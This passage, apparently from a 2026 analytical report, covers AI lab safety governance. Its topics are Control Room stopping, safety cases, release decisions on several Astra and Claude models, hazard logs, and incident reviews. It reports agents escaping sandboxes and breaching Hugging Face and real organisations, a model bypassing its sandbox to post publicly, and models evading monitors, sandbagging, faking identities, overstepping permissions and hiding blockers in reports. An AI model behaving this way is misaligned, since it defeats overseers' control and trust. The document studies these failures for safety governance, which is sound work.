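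The automatic pause in the guidelines would not have helped, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert in time, and here somebody had responded within minutes. The delay was in deciding to stop. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which makes stopping quicker once somebody has made that decision. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request.

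The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how a monitoring program can also send the order itself, which could remove the human delay. Whether staff would tolerate that depends on the number of false alarms. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published that number, or how often it has used the system.

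After the incident, OpenAI halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Three days earlier, during the halt, OpenAI had published its guidelines on what a safe run requires.

### What the reviews cost

The delay was two weeks in August for models intended for release, longer for the largest run, and 11 days in September. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its research environments. Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies widely between jobs.

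Pausing also gives rivals time to catch up. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

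These costs are large enough to tempt a company to restart early, but small compared with the damage described in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. A company can also avoid some of them by acting earlier. If it isolates its test environments before it trains a dangerous model, it still pays for the engineering but doesn't leave a frontier run idle while the work is done.

### Rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

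Companies had long promised to review models before release. An early edition of METR's survey, covering Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. It also found that developers typically planned to run tests during training. The three companies have since taken different approaches to internal use.

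Anthropic relies on its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve internal uses of new models, and on regular risk reports that can cover models the public cannot use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. OpenAI now asks for a safety case for each agentic research job.

Google DeepMind's approach reserves effort for the models most likely to need it, but it depends on someone having already measured the model's ability. It would probably have missed a break-in like July's, which happened in a test rather than a large internal deployment. Anthropic's approach gives one person clear responsibility, but it covers tests only if they count as a "use". OpenAI's rule covers tests most directly but requires far more paperwork. Good rules have not guaranteed containment at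 any of the three companies. Frenkel and colleagues report that models also escaped their test environments at Google and Anthropic.

### What anyone can know before a run

When reviewers assess a training run before it starts, the model it will produce does not exist yet. They can inspect the training tasks, the sandbox and the monitoring, but they can judge the model's behaviour only from earlier versions and smaller runs.

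Evidence about monitoring can be fairly good. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. In the real incident, more than 30 hours passed between that point and the breach of Hugging Face, so the new system would have given staff time to act. But OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, and a future model may misbehave differently and leave different traces.

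Tests of containment have a similar limit, which matters more in larger runs. If a model tries to break out of its sandbox 3,000 times and always fails, its chance of success could still be as high as one in 1,000 per attempt, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If it tried to escape in only one of every 100 tasks, a run of a million tasks would contain 10,000 attempts, and up to ten might succeed. Training could also make the model better at escaping. The test itself cannot be made completely safe either, because testers have to put a capable model in a sandbox that might not hold it. OpenAI therefore asks for a safety analysis before such tests.

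Evidence about alignment is the weakest. A large run is meant to produce a model that can do more than its predecessors, so good behaviour in a smaller run can only partly predict how the new model will behave. A sensible safety case would justify training up to a certain point, specify which results would stop the run, and require another review before it continues.

### Whether a company can judge its own restart

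OpenAI has shown that it will stop expensive work, but both general pauses followed an escape, and neither began with a reviewer's veto. The hold on the largest run in August is more encouraging, because OpenAI imposed it before anything had gone wrong in that run. The company then used its own criteria to decide when the run could go ahead.

How honest a dissent report is depends on how safely its author can speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whoever is right, the next person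 asked to write a dissent report will still work for the company whose training run it might delay.

Outside assessors could make the decision to restart more credible. Those OpenAI engaged in November will concentrate on models in training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases", a phrase Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine and report, but OpenAI will still decide whether to restart.

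OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards under which every company would have to show adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set limit of ability. They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness when assessing reinforcement learning, which produces many of those gains. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

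## How assessments have decided releases

Most safety frameworks have a similar rule for releasing a model. If the model stays below every capability threshold, the company may release it. If it reaches one, the company must put the matching safeguards in place, and the risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains how the company applies this rule. Once a model reaches High capability, staff report how well each safeguard works and how much risk they think remains. The Safety Advisory Group considers this report alongside the model's abilities and the threat models. It also considers whether other companies have released equally capable models, and with what safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them too weak.

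If the safeguards are too weak, the group recommends better ones or a different form of release. The framework doesn't mention ruling out a release for good, and the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A refusal therefore delays a release or changes its form. That is reasonable when the company can fix the problem, but it steers the discussion towards how to make a release possible.

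The rule also leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no figure for what is sufficient. Two companies could agree on what a model can do and how often its filters fail, and still make opposite decisions about releasing it.

### The possible outcomes

A company that has assessed a model can choose among five outcomes:

1. It releases the model to everyone on ordinary terms.
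2. It releases the model with limits, for example by blocking some kinds of request.
3. It gives access in stages, starting with a small group that it has vetted.
4. It delays the release until it has better safeguards or more evidence.
5. It does not release the model.

Companies often combine these measures. For example, they may release a model late, with limits for most customers and fuller access for a few. Staged access keeps the riskiest abilities from people the company doesn't know, and lets the company see how people use the model before it expands access. Seeing this early helps only if the company is willing to stop the rollout when it finds problems.

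### Six decisions from 2026

The table shows six decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Finding | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | OpenAI treated it as High in cyber as a precaution | Release with added safeguards | People might misuse it for cyberattacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Very low risk of sabotage, but higher than for earlier models | Restricted access | People might misuse its cyber abilities |
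| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical in cyber | Delay, then release with its most advanced cyber abilities held back for a small group | OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Anthropic treated one chemical and biological threshold as reached, but not the next | Release | The model called for the safeguards of the lower threshold only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work | No release | It did not meet OpenAI's bar for alignment |
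| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical in cyber, High in biology and in self-improvement | Release, with looser cyber limits for a small approved group | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |

Since releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch. These safeguards consist of the model's refusals, programs that screen for dangerous requests, and later checks that find and stop abusive users.

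Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it. The company had rated the model's risk as very low, but that rating was for sabotage by the model itself, so it does not conflict with the restriction.

The release of Claude Opus 5.5 was the most routine of the six. Anthropic placed the model between two thresholds, which determined the safeguards to use, and released it. Most decisions under a framework should be this routine if the developer has spaced the thresholds sensibly.

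### How OpenAI came to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was relying on preliminary tests when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Astra later got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. All 20 had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

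Experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both. It built a browser attack that started when somebody opened a file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it got from an ordinary account to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI described these safeguards publicly in the same announcement. They had to stop malicious users from developing attacks, and detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without permission. OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards met the framework's requirement for release. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

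OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for a Critical model and judged that it had met the standard within four weeks. It had probably started work on the safeguards earlier, and it did delay the model. But outsiders had no time to object to the standard before OpenAI applied it.

There is good evidence that the safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Screening programs and other checks still have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. The model behaves more cautiously with accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A separate monitor looks for unauthorised actions and can pause a task, which OpenAI admits will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

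OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. It had also staged access for its own staff. According to OpenAI, a new model of this kind had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most employees could use it as a coding agent.

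OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, shows the remaining risk most clearly. Monitoring was one of the safeguards against unauthorised actions, but Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

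OpenAI said it accepted this because Astra had evaded the monitors mostly when told to, and because it broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Those are fair points, although the second relies on alignment tests that Astra may have recognised as tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

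### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it told users about its work. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

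Jain said that there was a trade-off between laziness and overeagerness in agents, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. For example, a lazy agent asked to update a sales report might give up when it finds that it has no permission to open one of the files. An overeager agent might open the file with a password it found elsewhere, then report that everything went smoothly. OpenAI may have made the model more willing to overstep by making it more persistent.

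In five of the six decisions, the company released the model in some form, and a risk on its list determined which safeguards it added and who got access. Even a Critical rating, OpenAI's highest, led only to a delay of weeks and tighter access. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first outside release of a model rated High in self-improvement, and the company added more monitoring and stronger containment. The only model withheld was the one with faults that would show up in everyday work for honest customers. An assessor who started from how the model would be deployed would look for such faults first.

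That comparison suggests that considering a system's intended use can lead a developer to withhold a system it would have released if it had checked only a list of catastrophic risks. The decision has several other possible explanations, though.

The list of abilities may have influenced the decision after all. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber, so the withheld version between them was very probably Critical too. OpenAI has to guard against harmful actions that a Critical model takes without permission, and the *Preparedness Framework* names consistent obedience to instructions as one possible safeguard. A model that oversteps its permissions falls short on that safeguard. On this view, OpenAI withheld the model because an ordinary fault was dangerous when combined with a listed ability. OpenAI might have released a less capable model with the same fault.

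Commercial motives could also have played a part. A model that misleads customers about its work is a poor product whether or not it is dangerous, and OpenAI already had a strong model on the market. Withholding a minor update does a company much less commercial harm than withholding the first model of a new generation, but this decision still did some. Jackson notes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

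Jackson expected people to call the decision a publicity stunt, meant to make the technology seem powerful. He doubts this, partly because investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Political pressure seems a more plausible contributing reason, though it would give a company good reason to be careful as well as to look careful. OpenAI had halted training after a model reached the internet, and had disclosed that its agents had visited the websites of two American government agencies. CBS News reported that executives of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

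The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November makes OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", meaning that a model hides obstacles it ran into. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This closely resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

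GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse in this respect, or its tendency to exceed its permissions may have been the deciding fault. OpenAI may also have become more willing to accept the problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing alone doesn't show that money influenced the decision. Jain's statement included no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

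OpenAI did not hold GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, to the standard it applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Jackson writes that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It took unauthorised actions of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had, but it stayed on sale. Withdrawing a product that customers rely on is more disruptive than cancelling one they have never used, so a company may tolerate a fault after release that would have led it to cancel the release.

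### How much six decisions can show

Only one of the six decisions was a refusal, which is too few to establish what kind of finding leads companies to withhold models. If GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on biological safeguards instead, the same table would support the opposite conclusion. The cases are also not independent, because three concern successive versions of Astra and all six come from two companies. The table also leaves out models that a company keeps to itself, such as the stronger "Model 2" that Anthropic had no plan to release, according to Axios.

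Even the evidence behind the refusal has a known weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect them to behave better in tests. Tests like these could therefore lead a company to withhold a model that would have behaved acceptably. But the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave. If GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, the difference was probably real.

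The findings about listed risks are uncertain as well. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold and slightly better overall on those for the Critical threshold. An outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. He thinks it probably doesn't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident. OpenAI kept the rating at High and began to prepare for Critical by working out four scenarios in detail. If it finishes that work in time, it could have a standard for Critical models in biology before such a model exists, unlike in cyber, where Astra came first.

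### Rules that let a company relax

A framework can require a company to pause development but allow exceptions when a competitor does not pause. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

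The argument for such a condition is that a pause by one company may make the world less safe. If the most careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies will soon have the most powerful models, and the developer that stopped will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. A company with a clear lead can pause without losing much.

This condition is a weakness because the leading companies are usually close together. The promise therefore stops applying when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. If three developers are level and each will pause only if it is ahead, none of them has to pause, and each can cite the others as the reason, even if all three would prefer that everyone paused.

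Companies still paused voluntarily after the change. OpenAI halted some of its training twice later in the year and Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, so the news site Transformer's headline about the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, turned out to be premature. But a company that has firmly promised to stop has to explain itself when it carries on, and Anthropic now faces less of that pressure.

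OpenAI's exception is narrower and applies to safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It argues that such a release could raise the risk in the world whatever OpenAI does, which would make its own safeguards less effective. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, share information to support that claim, and judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

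An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attackers, and those on a rival's equally capable model stop 50. Attackers can try both models, and their chances of success with each are independent. About 53 of the 100 will then get help from at least one model. If OpenAI lets its safeguards weaken until they stop only 80, the number rises to 60. OpenAI's safeguards would still stop far more attackers than its rival's, but seven or eight more attackers would get help. OpenAI's safeguards would make no difference only if the rival had no working safeguards.

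The clause does not define a "meaningful" rise, so OpenAI would decide what counts as one. It would also have trouble confirming how well a rival's safeguards work, since companies keep many of the details private. The duty to stay more protective prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but it still allows that developer to influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

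Rivals' releases can also affect an ordinary decision, because the Safety Advisory Group considers them when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to ordinary decisions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so readers might learn that a rival's model was the deciding factor, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose this separately.

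Anthropic has had another kind of exception, for its own staff's use of new models. A goal that Anthropic set in February and retired in October required it to finish an alignment assessment before publicly releasing a model significantly more capable than those it had already reported on. For internal use, the policy was that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary deployment before the assessment is complete. Anthropic would then examine these decisions in its risk reports. Early internal use can produce useful evidence about a model, but it exposes staff to the model's risks before the assessment is finished.

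### Who should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. He notes that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. He adds that any company would have a financial incentive to ignore a danger, because having the best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, and that developers who have fallen behind have even more to gain from doing so. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

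David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised President Trump on AI, has said that the companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings are "becoming a panic", according to CBS News. Opponents of restrictions also argue that slowing American research could let China get ahead. Companies know their own models best and can act faster than officials, but their knowledge of a risk does not entitle them to accept it on behalf of people who never agreed to it. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the harm falls on patients who had no part in the decision to release it.

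OpenAI agrees with some of Jackson's criticism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks. He called for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do, including independent assessments. These would cover only the few companies with the most capable models, sparing small developers and most open models. He said that companies should put safety ahead of faster progress when they cannot have both. He also announced support for four California bills, including one to designate qualified assessors and one to set standards for AI auditors.

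Lehane did not propose that a government approve each release, and OpenAI's later proposal for shared limits on AI ability leaves the role of governments open. InfoCom reports that OpenAI released the proposal a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive presented his own ideas for legislation. Under OpenAI's plan, society would decide how far AI may surpass people. Common standards would also remove the excuse that a rival is less careful, which underlies both companies' exceptions.

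OpenAI suggests that before a model passes the first of these limits, its developer should mainly have to show that people can still monitor it. That would be a demanding test for OpenAI's own recent releases. It released both GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. Whether either would have passed depends on where the limit is set, and a company with a finished model should not set it alone.

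Government approval also has problems. Officials would need to understand the evidence and reach a decision within weeks, and their motives would be political rather than commercial. President Trump has called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". An administration that held this view might approve everything, and another might block a company it disliked. Approval could also help a company avoid blame if its model later did harm.

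The release decision could be divided so that the law sets the tolerable level of risk, independent assessors check the company's evidence against it, and the company can still withhold a model that passes. The company's knowledge would still count, but the company could no longer set its own passing mark. An official body would need the power to block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models and publish its findings, but it lacks that power. The scheme would also need a stated tolerance for risk, and neither governments nor companies have agreed on one.

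Courts can judge a company's conduct after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. A court could penalise carelessness financially, which might change later decisions, but usually long after the model in question had come out.

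## Keeping the assessment current after the decision

A release decision relies on evidence about one version of a model, tested in one setting on particular dates. Suppose an AI company has shown in a safety case that its coding agent is unlikely to leak a firm's data. Over the next six months, the firm connects the agent to staff email, which gives it a second way to send data out. The AI company trains the model further, and the new version keeps trying for hours where the old one gave up. A user discovers a prompt that gets more out of the model than any tester did. The firm's sales team starts using the agent, although the company assumed in its safety case that users could read code. Somebody publishes a way to get past the agent's filter. These changes make much of the safety case wrong, even though nobody has edited it.

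Even small changes can make an assessment outdated. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A safety case may also have included a false assumption from the start, so the people who maintain it have to look for old mistakes as well as new developments.

### Logs, triggers and reviews

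Engineers keep track of all this in a hazard log. Each entry records what the safety case claims about a hazard, the evidence, the safeguards, and what would show that the claim had failed. It also names an owner, who is responsible for the entry and can stop the work or quickly reach somebody who can. Without a named owner, a warning may pass through several teams that each assume another is dealing with it.

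The best time to write down the conditions that would invalidate a risk assessment is before release, when nobody yet has to defend a product that customers are using. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A condition such as "if the agent gets access to email" is more useful than "if the model's abilities change significantly", because people can disagree about what counts as significant.

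For some conditions, the firm needs an indicator and a set value at which it will act. One claim about the coding agent was that every confidential file carries the right label. The firm could check 500 random files each week and act if it finds even one wrong label. If 20 of its 20,000 files had wrong labels, one check would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one, and four checks would have about an 87 per cent chance. The firm would have to decide whether it could accept that finding an error might take several weeks, or whether it needed a larger sample.

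Scheduled reviews can catch slow changes that don't trigger a review on their own. OpenAI says that every six months it will decide whether to update the risk reports for the most capable of its models covered by the EU's AI Act. It will update a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, a riskier use or a serious incident, has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk. It also reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

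OpenAI gives three grounds for skipping a six-month update: the model's abilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. The first does not account for attackers, who can improve while the model stays the same. The second relies on a plan that may fall through, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

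Six months is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, The Next Web reports. Between those dates, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside systems. A company cannot produce a report that long often enough to replace a log that staff can change the same day.

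Incident reports help keep a safety case current only if someone revisits the claim that the incident contradicted. Under OpenAI's response plan, warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then look for the cause, fix it, and check whether the law requires them to report the incident. They could do all of this properly and still leave a false claim in the safety case.

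### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed automating part of the work of keeping a safety case current. Updating one by hand is slow and expensive. Developers in other industries usually write a safety case before deployment and don't have to update it often, but AI systems change so quickly that their safety cases need frequent updates.

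Cârlan and colleagues propose that developers store the safety case in a form that software can check against the current state of the system. When something changes, the software would flag the claims that may no longer hold. Claims would also have safety performance indicators, an idea borrowed from work on self-driving vehicles. If an indicator passed its limit, people would decide whether to revise the claim, collect more evidence or restrict the system. The researchers demonstrated the method on a template for safety cases about cyberattacks.

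Anthropic's eleven-month failure to run its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations shows how this could help. An indicator for the share of conversations the filters check would have been below 100 per cent from the first day if whoever set it up had included contractors in the total. If they had counted only customers, it would have stayed at 100 per cent. Software can monitor only the assumptions somebody has written down, and Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be sound.

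### One log entry, from first signal to changed claim

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to work out how a log entry might have developed before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The entry is an invented example that uses real events.

The hazard is that agents could act on systems outside their research environment. The entry's claim is that "agents in offline research jobs cannot reach the internet or communicate with one another." One confirmed case of either would disprove it. The owner is the head of research infrastructure.

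| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What the entry would have called for |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Mark the claim as false, warn every team that relies on it, and pause hacking tests |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board | Stop the test, because the claim it relied on was false |
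| 5 July | Somebody had gained full control of a software service that the agents shared | Examine every other service that agents can reach, as well as this one |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses were closed, and OpenAI resumed hacking tests | Restart only under a claim that the new evidence supports |

On 27 June, the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, at least two groups of employees had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled security incidents still did not know about it or what it meant. A shared log is most useful in this situation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

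The repairs in early July supported the claim that agents could not use the weaknesses OpenAI had just closed, but not the original claim. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different weakness. The owner could have changed the claim to say that agents may get past any single barrier, but a second barrier or a monitor will stop them before they reach an outside system. That claim requires different evidence, including a test of how quickly someone responds to an alert. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research environment on a similar assumption, with several independent controls in case one fails.

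A trigger that stops every job after one forbidden connection would interrupt a lot of harmless work, because agents often probe their surroundings. OpenAI is now developing triggers that depend on how severe the behaviour is.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had given some thought to the setting of these tests, designing the environment to prevent uncontrolled network access while still letting agents install the software they needed. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability.

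OpenAI had not foreseen that agents would cooperate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had also given many agents tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

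OpenAI's risk list included hacking, but a list of outcomes would not have led anyone to ask what an agent does when its task cannot be solved, or what supposedly separate agents share. An analysis of the setting might have raised both questions. The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible, and a diagram of the environment would have included the shared service. The analysts would still not have known about the service's undiscovered flaws, and in the spring they might have dismissed cooperation among hundreds of agents as far-fetched.

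In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The test had put the model in a much more dangerous setting than the product would.

Besides pausing training and extending its monitoring, OpenAI said it would specify which teams respond to misbehaving models, who can stop the work and who approves a restart. It is too early to say whether these changes address the causes. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to check whether a developer's fixes would reliably address the root causes, a process that could take weeks or months.

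### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work for very long periods without help and that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use by staff before the break-in, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but another set of instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results publicly.

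OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

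A risk list would probably not have revealed this problem, because posting a result in the wrong place falls far short of severe harm and OpenAI had set no threshold for working independently over long periods. Analysts studying the setting could have found the conflicting instructions, since they list everyone who can give the agent orders. The hour of effort, which came from a change in the model, would have been harder to predict. OpenAI discovered the problem by giving a few people access and observing the results.

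OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its staff found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. It had monitored models' reasoning mainly in employees' coding work, and less in research jobs such as tests. If a log entry on persistent models had listed every place where OpenAI ran them, somebody might have applied the lesson to the hacking tests sooner.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

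OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an environment built by another company, Irregular. They were told they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

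Anthropic had assessed how well its models could hack and, separately, how they behaved. It had not checked carefully enough that the test environment was sealed. Its behavioural tests had also never included a hacking exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest support for starting from the setting. Concern about cyberattacks was a good reason to run the tests, but it could not establish whether a particular computer was online. An analyst drawing the system would have asked about its connections early on, and somebody could then have tested them. The drawing would also have shown that two companies each had a part in keeping the environment closed. But nobody could have predicted from it that one model would stop after identifying its target as real while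 another would continue.

In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but their work did not cover these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Much of it protected customers' data and the models' weights, which a fictional network does not contain.

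Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that every task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It corrected this account in a later assessment, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

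Anthropic also simulated the worst incident. Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. One type of monitor would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. A safety case that relies on such monitors now needs to include this failure as a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt its argument.

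### What the incidents can show

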